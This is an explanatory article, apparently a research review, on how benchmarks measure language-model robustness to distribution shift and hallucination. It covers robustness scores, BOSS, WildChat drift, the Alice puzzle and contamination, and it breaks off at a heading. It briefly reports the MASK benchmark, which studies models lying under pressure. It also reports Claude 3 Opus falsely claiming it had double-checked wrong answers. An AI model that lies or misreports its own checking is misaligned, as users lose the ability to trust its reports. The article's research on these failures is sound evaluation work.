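# Out-of-distribution robustness and hallucination as separate measures of language-model reliability: what the benchmarks show

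## The two kinds of reliability and the terms used to measure them

A large language model, a program that produces text using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing, can fail its users in at least two ways. It can do well on one set of questions and badly on another that differs in wording, topic or date, which researchers treat as a lack of robustness to distribution shift. It can also state, fluently and without reservation, something that nothing supports, which they call hallucination. Developers and academics measure both with benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), but mostly use different benchmarks for each. Unreliability was the most common worry about AI in a study of more than 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, cited in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

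Accuracy, the usual headline score, is the share of questions a model answers correctly. An invented example shows how much it leaves out. Four models each answer 60 of 100 factual questions correctly. The examiner then rewords every question without changing its meaning or correct answer, and tests the models again.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
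| A | 60 | 10 | 30 | 58 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 0 | 58 |
| C | 60 | 10 | 30 | 42 |
| D | 60 | 40 | 0 | 42 |

The four models tie on a leaderboard but would be very different to use. With A or B, accuracy drops little when a user phrases questions in her own way, while with C or D it drops a great deal. A user who cannot check the answers would receive 40 false ones from B or D, compared with 10 from A or C.

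Real models come close to this pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right, and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and declined to answer 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and declined 52%. In *Brittlebench* (2026), Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues applied typos, padding, paraphrases and similar changes to familiar tests, and found that a single type of change altered the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases. They point out that a single accuracy figure doesn't separate how hard the questions are for a model from how sensitive the model is to the way they are written.

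### Data from the same source, and data from elsewhere

A statistical distribution describes how likely each kind of input is and which answers go with it. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions. Test data are in-distribution (ID) when the joint probability P(X, Y) of an input X and its correct answer Y is the same as in the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs. This difference is called a distribution shift.

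The shift can take different forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer to any given input does not, as with the examiner's rewording. A model that fails under this shift can't do on the new inputs what it could do on the original ones. In concept shift, the correct answer to the same input changes, as the answer to "Who is the prime minister?" can after an election, so a model may fail simply because it is out of date. In label shift, the mix of correct answers changes, as when the answers on a yes/no test are suddenly mostly "no".

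For people who build or use language models, a more practical sorting goes by what has changed:

- Topic or source. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, mention translation systems that learn from standard written text and then meet noisy posts from an internet platform.
- Time. A model fine-tuned (given further training) on last year's user requests meets this year's.
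- Style and wording. Rabanser and colleagues use the pair "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". Typos belong here as well: they cost Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, roughly 2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, according to Romanou and colleagues.
- Task format. The options of a multiple-choice question appear in a different order, or the options disappear and the model has to write out an answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts even the scoring rule as part of the distribution. On that view a model tuned to tests where guessing is free meets a shift as soon as wrong answers cost points.
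- Operating environment. An agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, finds that a database returns its fields in a new order or writes dates differently.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied distribution shift in ordinary use in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They took English requests from WildChat, a collection of about a million real requests to OpenAI models, and grouped them by period, type of user and place. For each test, they fine-tuned one model on requests from a different group or an earlier period, and a second, the "oracle", on requests from the same source as the test. Another model then judged which of the two had answered better. In one case, a model trained on months 0 to 3 and tested on month 7 lost 53% of its comparisons with the oracle and tied 15%. The average loss rate across all 192 settings was 73%.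 The loss rate measures how often the oracle's answer was better, not how much better it was, and the fine-tuned models were small (7 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model). The results are therefore good evidence that ordinary requests drift, but weaker evidence about how far a leading commercial model would degrade.

Outsiders also rarely know what today's large models were trained on. As Hupkes and colleagues pointed out in 2022, nobody without access to the training data can show that a test item was really unseen. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a model can then look robust only because the benchmark resembles something it trained on. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by starting with a corpus of simple machine-written stories that should contain no typos, so typos are new to a model trained only on those stories. Nobody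 can do that with a frontier model, so the workable substitute is a relative definition, in which OOD means "from a different source than the reference test". The robustness gap is then accuracy on the reference test minus accuracy on the shifted one, which is 2 points for A and B and 18 for C and D.

All of these shifts can happen without anyone trying to make the model fail, whereas an adversarial attack is deliberate. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) describes a search for altered MMLU questions that one chosen model gets wrong after answering the originals correctly, while the other models keep their scores. Such an attack gives an idea of the worst an opponent could do, but little idea of how the model performs in ordinary use. The typos in Brittlebench fall in between, since researchers made them artificially but did not target a particular model. Rabanser and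 colleagues exclude attacks from their reliability scores and consider only natural variation and accidental faults.

### What counts as a hallucination

Broadly, a hallucination is a confident claim that neither the facts nor the supplied text supports. Benchmarks use narrower definitions, which sometimes differ.

The main division is between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calls a hallucination intrinsic when it contradicts the text the user supplied or is not supported by it. For example, if a document says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars and the user asks where they took place according to the document, a model that answers "Paris" has hallucinated, even though the answer is factually correct. A hallucination is extrinsic when the model answers from memory and its training data do not support the answer. The paper's example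 is a request for information about Storyhouse, a nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop, to which a model responds by describing the shop's unique collection of novels.

Older papers use "extrinsic" differently. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, trace the word to work on tasks with a single source text, such as summarization, where it meant a statement that a reader could not verify from that source. The current meaning is also hard to test, because nobody outside the developer can search a model's training data. Benchmark builders instead check extrinsic claims against a stand-in such as Wikipedia, so in practice they treat "unsupported by the training data" and "unsupported by the world" as the same, though the two can differ. For example, a model whose data end in September 2023 may answer that the latest Summer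 Olympics were in Tokyo. For Bang and colleagues, this is a factual error but not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, define hallucinations as confident, plausible falsehoods, which would seem to include the Tokyo answer.

Hallucination is different from ignorance. Two models may lack exactly the same facts, but one mostly declines to answer when it lacks a fact, while the other makes something up. A model can also hallucinate when it holds the correct answer. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separate these errors from those where the model doesn't hold the answer, and they found them in every model and dataset they examined. *HACK* (2025) describes a way to provoke such errors by first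 establishing that a model consistently answers a direct question correctly, then trying prompts with the same meaning and looking for wrong answers given with high certainty. An error of this kind is both a hallucination and a failure under rewording, so the two kinds of unreliability overlap in at least one place, whatever the overall statistics turn out to be.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's own belief, with the intent that the listener accept it. A model's "belief" here means the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. They put each model under pressure to assert something false, asked it about the same fact neutrally, and compared the two answers. By this definition, a model that gives the same wrong date for a battle in both cases is inaccurate but honest.

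Ordinary reasoning errors are the hardest to separate from hallucinations. A model that miscounts the letters in a word has all the information it needs, unlike a model that invents a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues analyze both errors with the same mathematics but attribute the miscount to a poor internal representation and the invented birthday to the absence of any learnable pattern. Some taxonomies nevertheless list reasoning failures among the causes of hallucination, as *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) notes. Hallucination counts from a mathematics test and a trivia test may therefore measure largely different kinds of error.

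### Declining to answer, and knowing when to

Abstention means declining to answer, or answering "I don't know". It reduces false claims without adding knowledge, and a model that always abstained would never hallucinate but would be useless. A hallucination rate (unsupported answers divided by a stated total) therefore means little without the abstention rate. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark in Arctic science, includes questions for which none of the offered answers is right. The model it lists as ChatGPT Astra had the highest accuracy on the questions it answered, 54%, but abstained on 63% of the questions that did have a valid option.

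To abstain well, a model needs a signal of how likely it is to be wrong. Researchers judge that signal by its calibration and its discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results, so eight of ten answers given at 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is commonly measured by AUROC, the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence. If three right answers have confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones have 70% and 50%, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

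A model can be well calibrated without discriminating well between right and wrong answers, and vice versa. Suppose model B gave every answer a confidence of 60%. It would be perfectly calibrated, since 60 of its 100 answers are right, but its confidence wouldn't help a user pick out the 40 wrong ones. If it instead gave 99% to each right answer and 95% to each wrong one, it would be badly overconfident, but a user could remove every error by discarding answers below 97%. Discrimination is therefore more useful than calibration for cutting hallucinations, but uncertainty estimates don't always provide it. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 ways of estimating uncertainty on three small open models and found that the link with hallucination was often weak and varied widely between tasks.

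### Rankings, and what "separate axes" would mean

A capability ranking orders models by a composite of many benchmark scores, typically in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. It roughly indicates which model is better overall, and many people also treat it as a measure of reliability. As an example, suppose five invented models, P to T, are ranked from first to fifth, and the examiner gives them the original test and the reworded one.

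| Model | Capability rank | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reworded | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 90 | 85 | 5 |
| Q | 2 | 80 | 71 | 9 |
| R | 3 | 70 | 68 | 2 |
| S | 4 | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| T | 5 | 50 | 44 | 6 |

Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same models agree, from +1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (exactly reversed). Spearman's version takes the difference d between each model's two positions and computes 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models. The five models have the same order by reworded accuracy as by capability, so the correlation is +1. Their order by robustness gap, smallest first, is R, S, P, T, Q. The squared differences from the capability order add up to 22, so the correlation is 1 − 132/120 = −0.1. With so few models, strong agreement can arise by chance, since eight of the 120 possible orders, or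 one in fifteen, would have a correlation of +0.8 or more with any given ranking. In a real case with more models, Ren and colleagues compared 27 by the amount of computation used in training, and found a correlation of +0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

Two properties are separate axes if a model's score on one is a poor predictor of its score on the other. The properties are separate in this sense among models A to D, which were constructed so that every combination of steady or brittle with cautious or guessing occurs once. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the dimensions of reliability, including robustness and predictability, are independent of raw capability. In their tests of 15 models, recent gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. But even if a score is defined so that it does not depend on accuracy, the two could still rise together across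 actual models, for example because the same companies work hard on both.

Whether robustness and hallucination are separate from capability, and from each other, therefore has to be tested, and the answer depends on the metric. For robustness, the same two test runs of the five models give a correlation of +1 or −0.1, depending on which column is used. The choice of metric also matters for hallucination. Suppose one model knows 90 of 100 answers and guesses wrongly on the other 10, while a weaker model knows 50, guesses wrongly on 25 and abstains on 25. The stronger model hallucinates less as a share of all questions (10% against 25%), but more as a share of the questions each model could not answer (100% against 50%).

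## How robustness to distribution shift is scored

Suppose model U answers 90% of the questions on a reference test correctly and 72% on a shifted one, while model V answers 80% and 68%. Researchers commonly turn such pairs into one of four robustness scores, and which model ranks higher depends on the score they choose. In the formulas, a_ID is accuracy on the reference test and a_OOD is accuracy on the shifted one.

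| Score | Formula | Model U | Model V | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD accuracy | a_OOD | 72% | 68% | U |
| Robustness gap | a_ID − a_OOD | 18 points | 12 points | V |
| Ratio | a_OOD / a_ID | 0.80 | 0.85 | V |
| Effective robustness | a_OOD − β(a_ID) | −3 points | +6 points | V |

The function β gives the OOD accuracy one would expect from a model with a given ID accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed effective robustness because a model may do better on shifted data simply by being better at the task in general. To find β, researchers test many ordinary models on both sets and fit a line through the results. They usually stretch the accuracy scale first with logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), since a straight line on the ordinary scale would eventually run past 100%. This gives

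β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b),

where expit reverses the logit, and w and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line. The table uses an invented line with w = 0.75 and b = −0.55. On that line a typical model with 90% on the reference test gets 75% on the shifted one, and a typical model with 80% gets 62%. U therefore falls 3 points short of expectation and V beats it by 6.

U is still the better choice for someone who will use the model only on shifted data, because it gets more of that data right. The gap and the ratio correct only crudely for general ability. A model that guesses at random on yes/no questions scores 50% on both tests, so it has a gap of 0 and a ratio of 1. The two scores can also rank models differently. A model that falls from 50% to 35% has a smaller gap than U (15 points against 18) but a worse ratio (0.70 against 0.80).

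An intervention can give a model positive effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on shifted data. Taori and colleagues took image models trained adversarially, to resist tiny malicious changes, and tested them on neighboring frames of the same video. These models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but among models with the common ResNet-50 design, such training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points on average. Their OOD accuracy fell, but by less than their reduced ID accuracy predicted. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention causes.

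### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness is only useful if a line fits the data, and in image classification it often fits very well. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and on shifted alternatives. One was ImageNetV2, a second test set that other researchers collected by closely following the original procedure. Standard models all scored lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, but their ImageNet accuracy predicted the lower score almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation that the line accounts for) that rounded to 1.00. For ObjectNet, which shows objects in more varied scenes, the R² was 0.95.

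Most techniques designed to improve robustness left models on the line. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small and unreliable. Two models were trained on the same 300 million Google images, and one scored 1.1 points above the ImageNetV2 line while the other scored 0.23 points below it.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbors to modern neural networks. Over 1,060 models, accuracy on a standard set of small images predicted accuracy on a newly collected version with an R² of 0.997. For satellite photographs, where the new test images came from later years, R² was 0.984. Making a model larger, training it longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the same line relating the two accuracies.

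Miller and colleagues also offer a simple theory. Two classes of data points form two round clouds, and a linear classifier has to separate them. Its accuracy depends on the distance between the clouds compared with their spread. A shift multiplies the distance by α and the spread by γ, and also pushes the clouds in some random direction. When the data have very many dimensions, the random push hardly affects a classifier whose training held no information about it. Then

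Φ⁻¹(a_OOD) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(a_ID),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α/γ = 0.7, a classifier at 90% falls to about 82% and one at 80% falls to about 72%, so everyone loses accuracy and nobody changes rank. The theory also predicts when the line should break. One case is a shift that changes the shape of the clouds, and an experiment bears this out: R² was only 0.44 when Miller and colleagues added isotropic Gaussian noise (equally strong in every direction) to images, but 0.93 when the Gaussian noise had the same covariance as the images themselves. Another is extra training data that happen to contain information about the shift, which matters a great deal for language models.

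Where the line holds, OOD accuracy closely tracks ID accuracy and ranks models in nearly the same order. The residual is a model's distance above or below the line. An ordinary least-squares fit guarantees that the residuals have no linear relation to ID accuracy among the fitted models, on the scale used for the fit, so the lack of one is not a finding about the models. When R² is 0.99, the models' residuals also differ very little.

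Under some shifts, models with similar ID accuracy differ widely in OOD accuracy. On slides of breast tissue from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. In language, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) tested 100 training runs of one model design, BERT, that performed similarly on the reference test but very differently on sentence pairs built to catch shallow word-matching. The relation between ID and OOD accuracy can even be negative. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets on which higher OOD accuracy came with lower ID accuracy, so keeping only the models with the best ID scores would exclude the most robust ones. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that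 noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to produce a negative relation.

A model's measured robustness also depends on the reference test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, using a newer version of CIFAR-10 as the shifted test. With CIFAR-10 as the reference, the ImageNet models had 3.91 points of effective robustness. With ImageNet as the reference, the CIFAR-10 models looked more robust. A model scores relatively low on a reference test unlike its training data, so the line predicts a low OOD score, which the model then exceeds. When Shi and colleagues predicted OOD accuracy from both reference tests together, the ImageNet models' advantage shrank to 0.56 points. This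 method requires a reference test matched to each model's training data, so it can be used only when those data are known.

### BOSS, and what it found about language

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced BOSS, the most systematic attempt to build a language benchmark on this pattern. BOSS combines 20 existing and new datasets and covers five tasks: judging sentiment, detecting toxic comments, deciding whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference), finding names in text, and answering questions by picking out a passage. Each task has one reference dataset and three shifted ones.

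Yuan and colleagues wanted reference datasets that were large and varied, and shifted datasets that came from different sources, differed in meaning and clearly lowered a model's performance. For sentiment, they started with seven candidate datasets and chose Amazon reviews of 29 kinds of product as the reference. They measured how similar the datasets were in meaning, then trained a model on the Amazon reviews and tested it on the rest. It scored 91% on Amazon, 93% on IMDb film reviews and 89% on Yelp reviews, so switching to IMDb or Yelp barely changed its score. It scored 50% on tweets and 47% on DynaSent, a set that includes sentences people wrote to fool a model. BOSS includes the tweets and DynaSent, along with a different set of film reviews.

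Choosing datasets by how far scores fall keeps the benchmark difficult, but BOSS therefore can't show how large a typical drop is. It also makes the effects of shift and difficulty hard to separate, since a sentence written to fool a model may simply be harder. Taori and colleagues had a partial safeguard against this, because earlier work had found that people do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2.

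To see how ID and OOD performance move together, Yuan and colleagues varied model size, the length of training, the number of training examples and the share of the model that training could change. They found three patterns:

- In sentiment, name-finding and most toxicity tests, OOD performance rose in a straight line with ID performance, but more slowly, so the gap widened as models improved.
- In question answering, OOD performance rose slowly up to a turning point and then quickly.
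- In natural language inference, it mostly fell at first and then recovered, in a V shape.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that models in the last two groups first learn shortcuts, such as counting the words that two sentences share, and only later learn the task. In the one outlier, toxic comments that an automated attack had reworded, OOD accuracy fell steadily as ID accuracy rose. The straight-line relationship seen in vision therefore holds for much of language, but not all.

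Yuan and colleagues compared five methods designed for robustness with plain fine-tuning. The methods did little, and none helped on every dataset of a task. The best method, FreeLB, trains on slightly disturbed inputs. It raised accuracy on the reworded toxic comments from 57% to 64% but lowered accuracy on a set of implicitly hateful tweets from 64% to 62%. The worst method, combining several models, helped on only one dataset.

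Prompted large models behaved differently from fine-tuned ones. The table compares small models fine-tuned on each reference dataset with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, given a few examples in its prompt. The OOD columns show averages over the three shifted datasets. Scores are accuracies for the first three tasks and F1, which penalizes both missed and false answers, for the other two.

| Task | Fine-tuned, ID | Fine-tuned, OOD | gpt-3.5-turbo, "ID" | gpt-3.5-turbo, "OOD" |
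|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 91 | 57 | 88 | 73 |
| Toxicity | 89 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Inference | 89 | 46 | 68 | 50 |
| Name-finding | 80 | 54 | 40 | 44 |
| Question answering | 93 | 51 | 83 | 55 |

The fine-tuned models score higher on every reference dataset, and the prompted model has the higher shifted average on four of the five tasks. But on toxicity and name-finding, the prompted model did better on the "shifted" data than on the reference data, so its robustness gap is negative. That gap makes little sense as a measure of robustness, because the reference datasets were in-distribution only for the models fine-tuned on them, and gpt-3.5-turbo may have been trained on any of the 20 datasets. Yuan and colleagues considered a shift confirmed for large models only when the test data appeared after the training data ended.

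### When the training data are unknown

That problem persists. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell to about 41, from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Downloadable models are not necessarily more transparent. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

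New disclosure laws have done little to help testers determine whether a test question was in a model's training data. California has required developers to publish a summary of their training data since January 2026, and the EU has a similar rule. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure as listing public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labeled and user data. These categories are so broad that almost any test question could have come from one of them.

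A few developers publish all their training data, but checking it for test items is still hard. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, found it harder than expected to search the public training data of OLMo2, an open research model, for test items. They used statistical checks for contamination instead, most of which were inconclusive.

For most current models, testers have to infer that data is out of distribution (OOD). They may infer it from dates, from the data's source, or from having made the material so recently or so strangely that the model is unlikely to have been trained on it. Vision researchers ran into the same problem. According to *LAION-C*, a 2025 benchmark, blur and compression are no longer OOD for models trained on web images, because both are common in those images, so the benchmark uses six newly designed distortions instead.

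Tests of current language models differ from the BOSS design in several ways. Some alter familiar mathematics and logic questions, others disturb the tools and environments of agents, and others split real usage data by date or user. Fixed pairs of reference and shifted datasets are still used in related fields, for example in *OODBench* (2026), which tests models that handle images and text together.

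### Measuring shift in real prompts

The WildChat study by Seegmiller and Preum is one of the tests that split data from real use. It avoids the question of what was in a model's original training data, because both models in every comparison start from the same base model. Each comparison therefore isolates the effect of the fine-tuning data, and shift means a difference between those data and the test prompts.

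The study's framework, called LENS, also measures how large that difference is, which most robustness tests simply assume. It needs no correct answers or human labels. Its most informative measure, MAUVE, works roughly as follows:

1. Take 1,000 prompts from the fine-tuning data and 1,000 from the period, user group or place that supplies the test.
2. Turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar content lie close together.
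3. Sort the embeddings into clusters, and count what share of each set falls into each cluster.
4. Compare the two sets of shares. The result is near 1 if they match and near 0 if the sets hardly overlap.

For a baseline, Seegmiller and Preum did the same with 72 pairs of random samples from WildChat, which averaged 0.96. They also measured shared wording, how typical the prompts in one set are of the other set, and perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. Perplexity barely differed from the random baseline, perhaps because the base models had been trained on so much text that they assigned few requests a low probability.

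The 73% average loss rate covers three very different results. The remaining comparisons in each row are mostly ties.

| What differs | MAUVE (lower = more shift) | Losses to matched model | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

An out-of-date model nearly matched an up-to-date one, while a model trained on other users or another place almost never beat one trained on the matching group. This is partly because the two models in the time comparison were trained on overlapping periods, months 0 to 3 and months 0 to 7, whereas the groups of users and places were kept separate.

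MAUVE predicted losses well within the time comparisons, where both the measured shift and the losses grew as the training data aged. It was a poor predictor across the three kinds of shift, since user groups differed least by MAUVE but produced nearly as many losses as places, which differed most. This may be because heavy users tend to send the same template repeatedly. A model trained on their prompts would learn exactly what they want, even if the prompts as a whole resembled everyone else's. Label-free measures can therefore show an operator that users are drifting away from the training data, but finding out how much quality will drop requires testing the answers.

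Doubling the model's size didn't make up for the mismatch in training either. A model with 14 billion parameters lost to its matched counterpart about as often as a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family lost to its own. The larger model may still have given better answers than the smaller one, since each was compared only with a counterpart of its own size.

### Whether robustness on one test predicts robustness on another

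If robustness were a single property, a model that did better than expected under one shift would tend to do so under others. Boglioni and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and Mila, tested this on seven open models, four OPT and three OLMo2, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on up to 128 examples from one of two natural language inference datasets, SNLI or MNLI. They then tested it on the other dataset and six more.

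Raw scores would have given a misleading answer, because a model that improves at the task tends to improve on all the tests together. Boglioni and colleagues therefore removed the effect of ID accuracy. They saved each model at many points during fine-tuning, and for every shifted test d fitted a curve f that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. The residual at time t is

e(d, t) = a_OOD(d, t) − f(a_ID(t)).

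This is the same as effective robustness, except that it uses saved versions of one model instead of many different models. The residuals from each pair of tests were then correlated. A positive correlation means that when the model did unexpectedly well on one test, it tended to do unexpectedly well on the other.

The correlations between tests showed no general pattern. Two tests could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the correlations did not strengthen with model size. After training on SNLI, the largest models of the two families had about the same final accuracy on SNLI but very different accuracies on the other tests. Chance accuracy is 50% in every column.

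| Model | SNLI (ID) | MNLI | SciTail (science questions) | PAWS (scrambled paraphrases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion | 96.1 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 49.7 |
| OLMo2, 32 billion | 98.0 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 69.6 |

The choice of test dataset can change which model looks more robust, since OPT leads OLMo2 by 16 points on SciTail but trails it by 20 on PAWS.

The correlations are weaker evidence than these accuracies. On three of the seven shifted tests, the OPT models stayed close to chance throughout, so their residuals there are largely noise and wouldn't be expected to correlate with anything. The study also covers only one task, and its models are small and old by current standards. It follows individual models through training, so its results don't rule out a common factor across a large collection of today's models.

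Other results support the same conclusion, however. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes such as blur and noise at most weakly predicted robustness to natural ones. In BOSS, the same training method helped on one set of toxic comments and hurt on another. After controlling for ID accuracy, the evidence favors treating robustness as many separate properties, each tied to a particular shift. OOD accuracy can look like a single property because much of it is ordinary skill at the task, which carries over from test to test. A model can be robust to typos but brittle to new topics, so an average over several shifts depends heavily on which shifts the benchmark includes.

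## What happens when familiar test questions are altered

Testers rarely know what a model was trained on, but they can still give it new questions by altering ones that were probably in its training data. They change a question's names, numbers or wording, keep its structure and difficulty the same, and compare scores across the versions. GSM-Symbolic (2024) made the approach widely known. It turned grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset into templates with interchangeable names and numbers.

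Comparing scores on the original and altered questions can reveal different problems, depending on what was changed. New numbers usually change the correct answer, so a model that repeats a memorized answer gets the new question wrong. If the story changes but the numbers stay the same, a model that still recognizes the problem can recall the old answer and be correct. A lower score after this change suggests that the model relied on surface cues such as familiar phrasing. Neither change shows why a particular answer is wrong, because misreading a sentence and making an arithmetic error lower the score equally. The comparison is also valid only if the new version is no harder than the old one, which is often debatable.

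### The Alice in Wonderland problem

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, built their test on a simple question. Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because he has Alice's M sisters plus Alice herself. The number of brothers doesn't matter. The typical mistake is to answer M, which leaves Alice out.

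| Version | Brothers (N) | Sisters (M) | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Each model answered each version at least 30 times. Some prompts simply asked for the answer, some asked the model to think carefully, and some forbade any text besides the answer. In 60 attempts at each version, OpenAI's GPT-4 was almost never right on version 3 and almost always right on version 4, whichever prompt it received. Chance would move a score based on 60 attempts by about 13 points at most in either direction, which is too little to explain the difference. The difference doesn't show in GPT-4's average of 48%. Only two other ordinary models averaged above 40%, GPT-4o with 59% and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus with 51%. Many models, including Cohere's Command R+, were never right.

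To test whether the models could handle family relations and addition, Nezhurina and colleagues asked easier questions about similar families: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The last has the same answer as the original question, M + 1. Models that had scored near zero on the original got most of the easier questions right, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared. The models therefore had the necessary skills but did not reliably combine them.

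The team's earlier paper, *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024), describes further changes that should make no difference. Stating that Alice is female, which the word "she" already implies, raised average scores. Adding 60 to both numbers lowered scores for most models. On low-scoring versions the most common answer was M, which is incorrect, so a majority vote over repeated answers would not have helped. Many wrong answers also came with a confident explanation, so the failure of robustness produced a hallucination as well. Some of Claude 3 Opus's wrong answers included a claim that it had double-checked its reasoning and found no mistakes.

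Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, did much better. Nezhurina et al. tested them on three newer puzzles about friends, cousins and colleagues, with six versions of each. Averaged over all three puzzles, the largest ordinary models scored below 20%, most reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters scored between 30% and 60%, and OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70%. Most of the open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, still did far better on some versions than on others. o1-preview's scores varied much less, but on the colleagues puzzle they still ranged from below 60% to above 80% across versions that differed in only one number.

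The study's main weakness, which the authors acknowledge, is its narrow range of problems. Repeating a question 60 times gives a precise score for that question but little evidence of how a model would handle other kinds of problem.

### How leaked questions can make a model look robust

Contamination means that a model's training data contains test questions. If only the original question leaked, the original score is too high, and the model looks brittle when testers alter the question. If the template or several variants leaked, the scores on altered questions are also too high, and the model looks robust.

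Claude 3.5 Sonnet may be an example of the second case. Anthropic released it in June 2024, a month after the Alice problem became public, and it answered most versions almost perfectly, even when Bob replaced Alice. Nezhurina and colleagues then tried a variant they had not yet published. It says that Alice has 3 sisters and a brother, Bob, who has 6 brothers, and asks how many brothers Alice has. The answer is 7, counting Bob and his 6 brothers. On this variant the model's scores fell sharply and again differed between versions.

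Since Anthropic doesn't publish its training data, the team tested whether a leak could produce this pattern. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on examples made from the original template. Its scores on most versions of the original problem rose from near zero to near 100%, but it still did badly on the new variant. A leak can therefore create false robustness, though the experiment doesn't prove that this happened with Claude. Changing a benchmark's numbers also protects it only until its template becomes training data.

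Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for leaks more directly. For 513 MMLU questions, they hid one wrong option, told the model which option was right, and asked it to fill in the hidden text. Knowing the subject isn't enough to reproduce the exact wording of a wrong option, so a word-for-word match suggests a leak. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B reproduced the hidden option word for word in 21% of cases, and GPT-4o in 16%. Some options are guessable, such as the missing number in a regular series, so these rates probably overstate the leakage.

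The same paper includes a rewording test on 100 MMLU questions. Six models lost an average of 7 points when the new wording described things indirectly instead of naming them. The largest drops, about 20 points, were in law and ethics. But each subject had only about 17 questions, so one question was worth 6 points. Samples this small easily produce apparent drops, which makes the drops by subject weak evidence. GPT-4o, which had written the rewordings, gained 9 points on a set of plain paraphrases. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in how the test recorded its answers.

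### ThinkBench

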